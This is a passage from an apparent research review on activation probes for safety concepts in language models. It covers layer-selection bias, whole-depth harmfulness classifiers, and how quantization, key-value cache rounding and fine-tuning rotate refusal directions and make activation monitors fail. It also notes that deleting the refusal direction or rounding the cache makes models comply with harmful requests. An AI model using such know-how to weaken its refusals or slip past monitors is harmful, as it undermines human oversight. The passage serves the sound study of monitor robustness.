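With 50 examples per class and a true d′ of 1, the standard error of the estimated d′ is 0.21. If all 32 layers of a model have this true d′ and their estimates err independently, the largest estimate averages 1.44, which is 2.07 standard errors too high. The apparent AUC is then 0.85, while the true one is 0.76. Real layers share much of their error because the same texts pass through all of them. If the 32 layers behave like four independent ones, the apparent AUC is still 0.81.

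Choosing the best layer on the same data used to report its score biases that score upward, by an amount that varies a lot between studies. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer's apparent advantage over the output became a disadvantage. For probes that detect hallucinations in language models, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a bias of no more than 0.010. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that, in experiments generally, selection bias is largest when samples are small and the candidates are nearly tied, so differences of this size are to be expected.

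When layers nearly tie, which one scores best is also meaningless. In one medical model in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), the best layer was 2, 3, 8 or 10 depending on how the researchers extracted the activations, but the AUC changed by only about 0.002.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer by cross-validation within the training data, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. This keeps the choice from inflating the test score, but it can select a layer where the probe transfers badly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied such a rule to existing lie detectors and found that it would have selected layers 4 and 5 for two of them. They instead chose layers 22 and 36 using a separate dataset of deceptive role-play, and describe this as giving those probes an advantage. If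 an early layer separates the training classes by their wording, validating on more data of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

### Reading all the layers at once

Another option is not to choose. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, combined readings from every layer of nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. They used seven safety benchmarks: XSTest, WildJailbreak, JBB-Behaviors, DoNotAnswer, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat. At each layer, their method turns the activation of the prompt's last token into three signed margins, each positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side:

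- the distance to the average unsafe prompt minus the distance to the average safe prompt
- the same comparison using the eight nearest training prompts of each class and cosine distance
- the score of a logistic regression trained at that layer

This gives three profiles across depth. Thirteen numbers summarise each profile, and a final logistic regression uses all 39 to classify the prompt. For comparison, Sim and Park also fed raw scores from every layer into a logistic regression. To test transfer, they tested on each of the seven benchmarks after training on the other six.

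| Method | AUC, same benchmarks | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false positives, same benchmarks | AUC, unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, logistic regression | 0.941 | 69% | 0.842 |
| All layers, difference of means | 0.911 | 57% | 0.889 |
| All layers, logistic regression | 0.954 | 75% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 75% | 0.898 |

The two plain logistic-regression methods give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the number of layers they use. Using all layers raises AUC by 0.013 on benchmarks seen in training and by 0.047 on an unseen one, probably because the best layer for six benchmarks can be a poor one for the seventh. With Qwen3-1.7B and WildJailbreak, for instance, the chosen layer gave an AUC of 0.600, while all layers together gave 0.905.

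Most of the useful information in a profile is in its position, meaning how far the prompt lies on the unsafe side and at how many layers. The position features alone had an AUC of 0.954 on the same benchmarks and 0.898 on unseen ones, practically equal to the full method. Features that measure movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next reached 0.900 and 0.795. Features that describe the profile's shape, such as where it first crosses the boundary, reached 0.851 and 0.776. Adding the movement features raised the share of unsafe prompts caught on the three hardest unseen benchmarks (BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF) only from 29.8% to 30.4%.

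On those three, the simplest of the margins held up best. Distance to the class averages had an AUC of 0.837, against 0.825 for logistic regression, 0.789 for nearest neighbours and 0.821 for all three together. Sim and Park also measured how much separation each readout kept in the last third of the layers. Converted to d′, their averages are:

| Readout | Six training benchmarks | Unseen hard benchmark |
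|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Distance to class averages | 1.48 | 1.35 |
| Logistic regression | 3.96 | 1.20 |

Logistic regression loses more than two-thirds of its separation, partly because the benchmark changes and partly because of overfitting. The figure of 3.96 is inflated because it comes from the prompts Sim and Park used to fit the boundary. On new prompts from familiar benchmarks, the best single-layer probe has an AUC of 0.941, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2. By this rough comparison, overfitting accounts for more than half of the fall. After allowing for it, class averages have a small advantage over logistic regression on unfamiliar data and a clear disadvantage on familiar data.

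### Why would the middle be more linear than the end?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect linear directions at the last layer. The model computes the probability of each next token y from its final activation h as

P(y | x) = softmax(h·u_y)

where u_y is a fixed vector for that token. The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are therefore h·(u_king − u_queen), a linear function of h. Proofs that build on this formula apply only to the final layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, because between a middle layer and the output there are further layers that are not linear. Yet most experiments find the clearest separation and the most effective interventions in the middle, and several of the known nonlinear representations were found at the end.

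*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists some proposed explanations for why the last layers are worse. Late layers may compress classes that are already separable, which hurts performance on unfamiliar data, or squeeze each class towards its average. These proposals don't explain why the middle layers are linear to begin with. Lee and colleagues mention the speculation that networks tend to use encodings from which later layers can retrieve information with little computation, but they regard the question as open.

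The pattern has exceptions. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on several kinds of semantic task dipped at intermediate depth and were usually best in the last few layers. In Sim and Park's experiments, the final layer's average AUC on familiar benchmarks was 0.933, only 0.008 below that of the best single layer.

### Telling a layer-sensitive concept from a badly estimated one

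If the directions at two layers differ, the concept may have rotated, or the estimates may be noisy. To tell which, the researcher can split the examples in half, estimate the direction separately from each half at the same layer, and take the cosine between the two estimates. A low cosine means the direction is badly estimated. If the cosine is high within each layer but low between layers, the concept changes direction.

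Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ran this check on 17 concepts, including deception and the severity of threats, with about 250 pairs of sentences per concept. Across 29 models, the cosine between the start and the end of the stretch of layers where a concept forms averaged 0.285. In seven of those models, the split-half cosine averaged 0.970. Henry measured the split-half cosine where separation was greatest, and estimates at the start of the stretch are probably noisier. If the errors are independent, noise multiplies the cosine between layers a and b by about √(r_a·r_b), where r is each layer's split-half cosine. Even if r were 0.5 at the start, the corrected cosine would be 0.285 / √(0.5 × 0.97), or about 0.41, which is still a large rotation. One other model, Gemma-2-2B, had a split-half cosine of 0.760, so its rotations are harder to interpret.

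Rotation between layers doesn't by itself harm a probe used at the layer where it was trained. To find out whether accuracy depends on the layer, a researcher has to train a probe at each layer, test all the probes on the same held-out texts, and check whether the differences in accuracy persist when the texts are resampled.

Even a dip that passes this test may come from how the probe scores the activations. In all three versions of Qwen2.5 that Llorente-Saguer tested, the AUC of ordinary harmfulness probes fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, a dip so consistent that it is unlikely to be estimation noise. But the AUC of a probe that scored prompts by angle stayed above 0.95 at the same layers. Ranking by angle is equivalent to scaling every activation to length 1 and then applying a linear probe. The information was therefore present in linear form, and differences in the activations'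 lengths had probably obscured it.

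## What does quantization do to a concept's direction?

Developers often fit a probe on the original model, which stores each weight in 16 bits, and then deploy a compressed copy that uses 8 or 4 bits. This quantization adds rounding errors throughout the network. The errors could rotate the concept's direction, reduce the separation between examples with and without the concept, or shift all the probe's scores in the same direction.

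### Rounding error and outlier channels

With b bits, a quantizer has 2^b values available. If it spaces them evenly over the range of the numbers it has to store, the step between neighbouring values is

Δ = range / (2^b − 1)

and the rounding error is at most Δ/2. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes each step 255/15 = 17 times as wide.

Weight quantization rounds the weights once, before deployment. Activation quantization also rounds the numbers that pass between layers, every time the model runs. Key-value cache quantization rounds the keys and values, which are vectors that attention stores for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. *KVarN* (2026) points out that the error accumulates during a long reply, because the model computes new keys and values from rounded ones and then rounds the new ones too.

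A few channels with very large values can increase the quantization error. A channel is one coordinate of an activation, key or value vector. Suppose one channel ranges from −50 to 50 and all the others from −1 to 1. A 4-bit quantizer that uses a single scale for all of them has a step of 6.7, so it rounds the values in an ordinary channel to one or two levels, and nearly all the information in them is lost. If the ordinary channel had its own scale, its step would be 0.13.

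Large channels also matter when a developer rounds only the weights. If rounding adds an error E to a weight matrix, the layer's output for an input x changes by Ex. An input channel 50 times larger than the rest therefore magnifies the errors in its weights 50 times as much as the others do.

Quantizers limit the damage by giving each channel, or each small group of channels, its own scale. Smoothing also helps. It divides a large activation channel by some factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which makes the activations easier to round without changing the product. The average remaining error is a poor measure of the harm it does. In the *KVarN* experiments, correcting the worst 5% of cache errors brought the model's predictions closer to the original than correcting the other 95%, although the 95% contained more of the total squared error.

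### How far does the direction turn?

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the rotation of steering vectors in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A steering vector is a difference of means that a developer adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Bhandari and Wade ran the same pairs of contrasting texts through 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of each model, quantizing only the weights, and computed a separate vector for each copy at one layer near the middle.

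The quantized models' concept vectors had a cosine of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit vectors at 8 bits, and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the vectors from Llama-3.1-8B moved most (0.945 to 0.962) and those from Gemma-2-9B least (0.988 to 0.990). A cosine of 0.945 is an angle of about 19°. For round clouds, separation scales with the cosine, so at that angle a 16-bit probe reused on the 4-bit model would keep 94.5% of its separation. A d′ of 2 would fall to 1.89, and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.91.

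Those vectors controlled sentiment and the length of the model's reasoning, so the result may not hold for safety concepts. The most direct test of reuse would be to apply the 16-bit vector to the quantized model, which Bhandari and Wade left for future work.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which is the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions. Deleting this direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. After quantization that halved the models' size, the direction worked best at the same layer and token position as before, and the reported cosine similarity between the original and quantized directions was 0.996. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero,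 changed the best layer or position in four of five cases.

### How much of the rotation is noise?

Two estimates of the same direction differ even without quantization, because each comes from a limited number of prompts. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, argues that a cosine means little until one knows how large this difference is. Take n prompts per class, split them in half and compute a difference of means from each half. If the noise is equal in all d dimensions, the expected cosine between the two estimates is about

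1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the average spread per dimension. (The separation d′ divides by the spread along the concept direction instead.) In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ρ was between 33 and 61 depending on the layer. With 256 prompts per class, two halves of the data then agree only to between 0.978 and 0.994.

Varshney then tested the refusal direction in that model with 89 prompts per class. Its cosine with the 16-bit direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits, an angle of 15°. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from random halves of the data had an average cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The 4-bit result is three standard deviations below that average, so the direction did rotate. The comparison is conservative because the 16-bit and 4-bit directions came from the same prompts and share much of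 their sampling noise.

Chhabra and Khalili describe computing refusal directions from 128 prompts per class. If their cosine of 0.996 is based on those prompts, Varshney's formula gives an expected split-half agreement of 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how ρ carries over to a larger model. The reported cosine is higher than both, so Varshney's objection that it can't be interpreted without the number of prompts is much weaker here. Bhandari and Wade don't compare their cosines with a split-half baseline, so some of the 19° angle in Llama may be estimation error.

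Direct measurements of probes also suggest small losses. Varshney cites a benchmark by Duan in which the median change in AUC across 840 quantization tests was between −0.002 and −0.006. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes trained on the hidden states of 4-bit models reached an AUC of 0.998 on a set of true and hallucinated answers. The two kinds of answer were therefore still separable at 4 bits, but without a 16-bit comparison, the result doesn't show how much separation quantization removed.

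### Rounding error against random error

A 4-bit copy differs from the original by a particular pattern of errors, E. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, asked whether this pattern matters or whether any change of the same size would do the same. For the two models whose behaviour shifted at 4 bits, the study built several altered versions of the original weights W:

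- a mirror image, W − E
- three versions with E shuffled within groups of 64 weights
- three with Gaussian noise as large as E
- two with the real error at half and at double strength

The behavioural tests covered three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the forced-start test, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue the reply. In the free-start test, it received 400 jailbreak prompts (written to get around refusal) and wrote the whole reply to each itself.

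At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful continuations 6.2 percentage points more often in the forced-start test. The increase was 19.4 points (interval 6 to 33) when measured with human labels. Llama-3.2-3B instead complied with jailbreaks less often, by 10.3 points, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a jailbreak style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly.

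The shuffled and Gaussian errors moved individual copies by up to 7 points, but their average effects were close to zero (+0.4 for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama). The mirror image of the real error pushed each model the other way, and the effect of the real error grew almost in proportion to its strength. At half strength, the error already made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, although it hardly changed the model's predictions of ordinary text. The direction of each shift therefore depends on the specific rounding error, which may explain why refusal rises in some audits of quantized models and falls in others.

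Kaya also measured how far each altered copy moved the activations along the original refusal direction. A lower projection should mean more compliance. Some of the results fit and others don't:

| Model and test | Version | Change in projection | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| | Mirror image | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| | MXFP4 (another 4-bit format) | −0.61 | −0.7 |
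| Qwen2.5-3B, free start | 4-bit | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | 4-bit | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| | Mirror image | −0.13 | +3.7 |
| | Real error doubled | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | 4-bit | +0.11 | 0.0 |

In the ordinary 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, the projection fell further in the free-start test, where behaviour didn't significantly change, than in the forced-start test, where it did. In Llama, doubling the error had the strongest effect on behaviour but moved the projection in the wrong direction. Across all versions, the rank correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (not significant) and −0.54 for Llama (barely significant).

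These projections show how far activations from harmful and jailbreak prompts moved along a fixed direction, so they don't measure rotation. If harmless prompts moved equally far, the result would be only a threshold shift. But the movement varied between prompts. The interval around Qwen2.5-3B's average change of −0.80 implies a standard deviation of about 0.8, as large as the average change.

### Errors in the key-value cache

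Rounding the key-value cache can do far more damage. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights at 16 bits, rounded only the keys and values, and measured the share of each model's refusals that turned into compliance. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral-7B 15.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Qwen also lost refusals in ordinary serving software with an 8-bit floating-point cache, either 7% or 30% depending on the format.

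To find out why models differ, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the 3-bit rounding error lay along the refusal direction. It was 7.50 in Qwen and 0.91 in Mistral, a ratio of 8.2. Most of that ratio comes from the total error, which was 4.5 times as large in Qwen (131.7) as in Mistral (29.2). Qwen's error was also somewhat more concentrated along the refusal direction, with a share of 5.7% compared with 3.1% in Mistral.

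Qwen's failure also extended beyond safety. At 6 bits, its perplexity was already 1,803 times the normal value, and the share of prompts on which it followed all instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral is the better example of a selective failure because it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the change.

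Outlier channels probably explain much of Qwen's error. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found extreme ones in the key caches of two reasoning models built on Qwen, and traced them to very large constants that the models add when computing keys. Xu and colleagues found that rounding the keys alone caused at least three-quarters of the damage in eight of nine models.

In Gemma, using a separate scale for every 64 channels reduced the loss at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. In Qwen, finer scales reduced the loss at 4 bits only from 90.3% to 88.2%, whereas keeping the first two layers' cache at 16 bits reduced it to 1.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemma encodes safety in channels with a small range, which a shared scale flattens, and that Qwen's safety information partly overlaps its outlier channels. The overlap would explain why finer scales barely help Qwen, but not the original damage,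 because the widest channels have the most rounding levels. A simpler possibility is that the absolute error in the outlier channels is large enough to disrupt attention as a whole, and therefore nearly everything the model does.

### How can refusals fail while the direction survives?

A concept direction is computed by averaging over many prompts, so rounding errors that differ from prompt to prompt mostly cancel. With 128 prompts per class, independent errors shrink by a factor of √128, or about 11, in each class mean. They remain at full size in each individual activation, however, and can change the model's response to a request close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. In Kaya's forced-start test, even 8-bit copies changed the judged outcome for 3% to 10% of prompts. The changes went in both directions, so the overall rate stayed about the same.

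A quantization error common to all prompts cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other, so the cosine between the original and quantized directions stays at 1. The error still shifts the threshold a probe needs to separate the classes. In a simulation by Varshney, such a shift lowered a probe's accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0%, and resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the simulation instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, resetting the threshold recovered only 17% to 37%.

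The damage may also lie outside the direction, in later layers or other parts of the computation. Bhandari and Wade found that at 4 bits, before any steering, Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, while Llama's fell by only about two points. Yet Mistral's steering vectors had turned less than Llama's. Varshney also cites an audit by Kadadekar in which 4-bit models refused 12 to 68 percentage points less often, while the quality of their output held up. Probes in the audit were poor at detecting the change.

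### Do probes show where quantization will do damage?

One proposal is to use probes to decide which layers to round more coarsely. A developer would train a probe at every layer, find where the concept becomes readable, keep the layers up to that point at higher precision and round the later ones more coarsely. Testing the probe from that point again after rounding wouldn't show whether the plan had worked. Activations at layer 10, for example, don't depend on later layers, so rounding those layers can't affect a probe at layer 10, however much it harms the model's answers.

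Counting lost refusals is a fairer test. Xu and colleagues did this while rounding the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer eliminated 33 of 48 refusals, by far the most of any layer. Rounding the last layer eliminated 10, the second most, although the map would have marked that layer as safe to compress. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each caused a loss of more than 10% of refusals when rounded alone, and layer 31 caused the largest loss. The proposal may work for properties that a model finishes computing early, but refusal also depends on later computation.

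For harmfulness, probe accuracy may also differ too little between layers to show which ones to round. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of three models, and all of the probes were more than 90% accurate. They used the probes to decide how to round rather than which layers to round. They started with a Llama-2-7B chat model that had lost much of its safety training after fine-tuning on data that was 5% harmful. The probes came from the model before that fine-tuning.

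Their method adjusts the smoothing factors and the range of the weights, using 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. For harmless prompts, it keeps each layer's output close to the original. For harmful ones, it minimises

log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

where ĥ is the quantized activation and w and b are the probe's weights and offset. The loss falls as the activation moves further to the harmful side of the probe's boundary. With 8-bit weights and activations, the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful reply fell from 40.4% to 7.9%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 48.0% to 47.2%.

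A probe can therefore guide rounding towards safer behaviour, but the adjustment changes much more than the probe's direction and doesn't prove that the model relies on that direction. The approach reached a limit on a similar model trained on 10% harmful data, where using 4 bits for both weights and activations reduced harmful replies to 2.9% but also reduced accuracy to 28.4% and made the replies less coherent. Tan and colleagues attribute the low rate of harmful replies to damage to the model rather than restored safety.

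## Does a probe still work after the model is trained further?

A probe sometimes works almost as well after the model is trained further, and sometimes fails completely. Quantization is meant only to make a model cheaper to run, whereas further training is meant to change what it does. A developer may turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat or reasoning model, and a customer may then adapt that model to a particular task.

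### Reusing a probe on a model's successors

Tsatsos tested four base models, each with two successors. One is the developer's chat model. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger R1 model. Tsatsos trained a logistic-regression probe for harmful requests on each base model and applied it unchanged to both successors at the same layer.

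Tsatsos sorted the XSTest training prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts of one or two types and their unsafe counterparts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probe trained on seven groups and was scored on the eighth, with each group taking its turn as the test. These are the average AUCs, along with the angle by which the concept direction turned:

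| Base model (AUC of its probe) | Successor | Old probe | New probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | Chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | Chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | Chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
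| | Chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. On OR-Bench prompts, which were not in the probes' training data, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. A somewhat larger loss is possible, because the 95% intervals for the two smaller distilled models extend to −0.045 and −0.034, and Tsatsos considers these intervals too narrow.

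This stability is partly due to the classes becoming easier to separate in the successors. In all eight, a new probe scored higher than the original probe had on the base model. The original probe's AUC on the successors was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than the new probe's. An auditor who reuses a probe may therefore see no decline and still miss the improvement that retraining the probe would bring.

To judge whether 35° is unusual, Tsatsos computed 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from the possible splits of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three came from whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Distillation turned these directions about as far as the safety direction, so it seems to turn directions in general rather than harmfulness in particular. In three model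 families the safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 group-split directions, and in the fourth slightly less, with cosines differing by about 0.01. The prompt-length direction turned further than the safety direction in every family.

### Why so large a rotation does so little harm

The cosine rule for round clouds predicts that the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation that a new probe achieves. On the distilled models it kept more than that:

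| Distilled from | Predicted share (cos θ) | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82% | 98% ± 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 88% ± 19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 92% ± 11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 95% ± 11 |

The excess is suggestive but not firm, because its interval excludes zero only for the first model. On the chat models, the old probe kept 88% to 99%, which was more than predicted in two cases and less in the other two.

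An old probe can still work after the concept direction rotates, because changes at right angles to the probe's weights don't affect its output. Suppose the probe uses only the first of two axes. In the base model, the class means are 2 units apart on the first axis and equal on the second. After further training, they are still 2 units apart on the first axis but 1.2 apart on the second. The concept direction has turned by 31°, but the old probe separates the classes as well as before.

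The old probe misses the new gap on the second axis, and how much that gap adds to the separation depends on the spread there. If the spread within a class is 1 on both axes, a new probe can combine the gaps to reach a separation of √(2² + 1.2²) = 2.33. The old probe keeps 2/2.33, or 86%, which is cos 31°. If the spread on the second axis is 2, the gap there contributes only 1.2/2 = 0.6. The new probe then reaches √(2² + 0.6²) = 2.09, and the old one keeps 96%. One would expect the old probe to keep more than cos θ if distillation had moved the classes apart partly in noisy directions.

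Turning the probe's weights toward a low-variance direction is usually harmless too, because moderate weights there hardly affect the order of the scores, as the Mahalanobis cosine example showed. The exception is a tiny but very consistent gap, which a new probe could exploit with a large weight, though the usual penalty on the length of w discourages this. Tsatsos suggests that part of the measured rotation did not affect the probes' scores, but does not measure how much.

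### Probes that fell to chance

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) seems to conflict with this. It reports that in all three runs, probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps.

The information the probes used was still in the activations. Dingeto ran the same texts through two models, collected about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted an affine map, x ↦ Ax + c, from one model's activations to the other's. Fitting the map requires no labels, only pairs of activations from the same text. With the map, probes regained their original performance in all nine cases tested, six of which paired models trained separately from different random starts.

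Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of change it had to undo. A rotation of the whole activation space, which preserves lengths and angles, recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it took a change that also stretched or skewed the space and involved 16 to 64 dimensions. Changes limited to one or four dimensions recovered almost none of it. These results cover only three pairs of models, and two of the pairs were separately trained models, so the "about half" figure for further training of the same model is a single measurement.

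It also isn't an estimate of the quantity that Tsatsos measured. Tsatsos's rotation is the angle between two concept directions, and that angle can change when the space stretches as well as when it rotates. The two results therefore don't contradict each other on how much rotation matters. They do disagree on whether an old probe still works, and almost everything about the experiments was different:

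| | Probes that survived | Probes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 to 32 billion parameters | 8 layers, 256 numbers per token |
| Stage | After pretraining | During training from scratch |
| Training objective | Imitating reasoning, or becoming a chat assistant | Predicting the next token of template stories |
| Property read | Whether a request is harmful | Which name, place or object a story had mentioned |

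Dingeto doesn't name the model used in the drift experiment, but it was probably one of the small ones described in the right-hand column. Any of these differences could matter. A change in 64 dimensions affects a quarter of a 256-dimensional space, but less than 2% of the space in Llama-3.1-8B. Early in training, a model's internal layout is still changing, and 1,500 steps may have been a large part of the run, since related models in the paper trained for only 3,000. Harmfulness is also a broad category that many words and topics relate to, whereas the small models' probes were tested on identifying one exact word out of 8 to 20.

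Dingeto also describes a real collapse. Pythia-160M, a small language model, was trained with an extra objective that kept certain words readable from its activations. New probes could then detect those words with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. When training continued without the extra objective, the AUC of new probes fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 within 250 steps, and to about 0.80 after 2,000. That is close to the 0.77 to 0.80 of a model that never had the objective. The AUC for words outside the objective stayed at about 0.80 throughout. The added information hardly affected the model's behaviour, so ordinary training did little to preserve it. Each condition was run only once, but the result suggests that an artificially strengthened representation can be much less durable than one the model learned through ordinary training.

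### Light fine-tuning can still break a probe

Small size and early training can't be the whole explanation, because probes on larger, fully trained models also fail. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four concepts on chat-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the probes, without retraining them, after various updates to the models. Some updates were quantization, and the others used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA to add to it, where B and A are thin matrices.

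The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of the 840 quantization tests mentioned earlier, compared with 43% for LoRA and 54% for QLoRA, which trains the correction on top of a 4-bit model. After every kind of LoRA training, about 14% of the probes had an AUC below 0.70, while none fell that low after quantization alone.

Most of this damage was a change of direction rather than a collapse. In 42 checks, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also fitted label-free maps like Dingeto's, which repaired all 111 damaged cases in a smaller set of tests. A case had to regain only half of the loss to count as repaired, but the actual recovery was much better. For example, privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

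The results differed widely across the four concepts. The last column of the table below shows the approximate share of separation that remained, calculated by converting the median AUCs to d′. All figures include the quantization tests.

| Concept | Original AUC | Median change | Drops of 0.05 or more | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to refuse or answer (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 92% |
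| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 88% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 88% |
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 69% |

The harmfulness probe looks more than four times as fragile as the XSTest probe when judged by large drops in AUC, but the first three concepts lost similar shares of their separation. Much of the apparent difference arises because the AUC scale is compressed near the top. Privacy is fragile on both measures.

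Duan offers two possible reasons. First, two of the seven fine-tuning conditions taught the models to remove personal information, so they directly targeted what the probe detects. Second, the presence of a phone number or an address is a narrow property, which may lie in directions with little variance. A probe's weights can shift towards such directions without harm, but the probe is at risk if the concept lay in them from the start.

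For example, suppose a concept has a gap of 2 and a spread of 1 along the probe's direction, and the probe turns by 10° towards an unrelated feature. If that feature also has a spread of 1, the separation falls only from 2 to 1.97, and the AUC hardly changes. If its spread is 10, the turn adds noise of 10 × sin 10° = 1.7 to the scores, so the separation drops to about 1 and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76. A drop like this could have happened to the privacy probes, though Duan didn't measure the variance along their directions.

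The subject of the fine-tuning matters, but its effect varies between probes. Harmfulness probes degraded mainly under safety training and lost only 0.017 under privacy training, whereas the XSTest probes stayed almost unchanged even after safety training.

That last result is closer to what Tsatsos found, since those probes were also built from XSTest and also still worked after further training. Duan's greater losses for harmfulness may come from using a different dataset or reading the activations at a different place. Duan read them at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model replies, while Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of plain text. Neither study tested these explanations.

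The amount of fine-tuning data doesn't reliably predict how much probes degrade. DeepSeek's distillation on 800,000 samples harmed Tsatsos's probes less than a small LoRA correction harmed many of Duan's. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it imitate examples, may change the model even less. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, checkpoints trained this way from the same base models had concept directions with cosines of at least 0.999 to the originals, and the old probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002. But because these models barely changed, the result doesn't show that probes survive reinforcement learning in general.

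### When does the direction settle?

A model's saved checkpoints show when its concept directions become stable. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace tracked directions for harmfulness across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random initialization to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, they computed a direction for each of seven categories of harmful prompt: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each direction was the difference between the mean layer 15 activations for that category and for ordinary instructions. They also computed a general direction from all seven categories combined.

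The categories never merged into one direction. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general direction, and drugs and financial crime usually did too. Discrimination was further away, and privacy and hate speech were outliers, with privacy the furthest. This arrangement was mostly in place after the first thousand steps. The early stages of chat training moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the rest, but they remained distinct.

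The categories had different directions, but these changed at about the same points in training. For almost every category, comparing the direction across checkpoints showed three blocks of similar directions, one for early and middle pretraining, one for late pretraining, and one for the chat stages. Some of the boundaries may look sharper than they were because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, but the break between the base model and the first chat stage was too large for spacing to explain. The average activation of harmless prompts shifted at the same checkpoints as the averages for harmful ones. Like the control directions that Tsatsos tested, this suggests that training reorganised the whole activation space.

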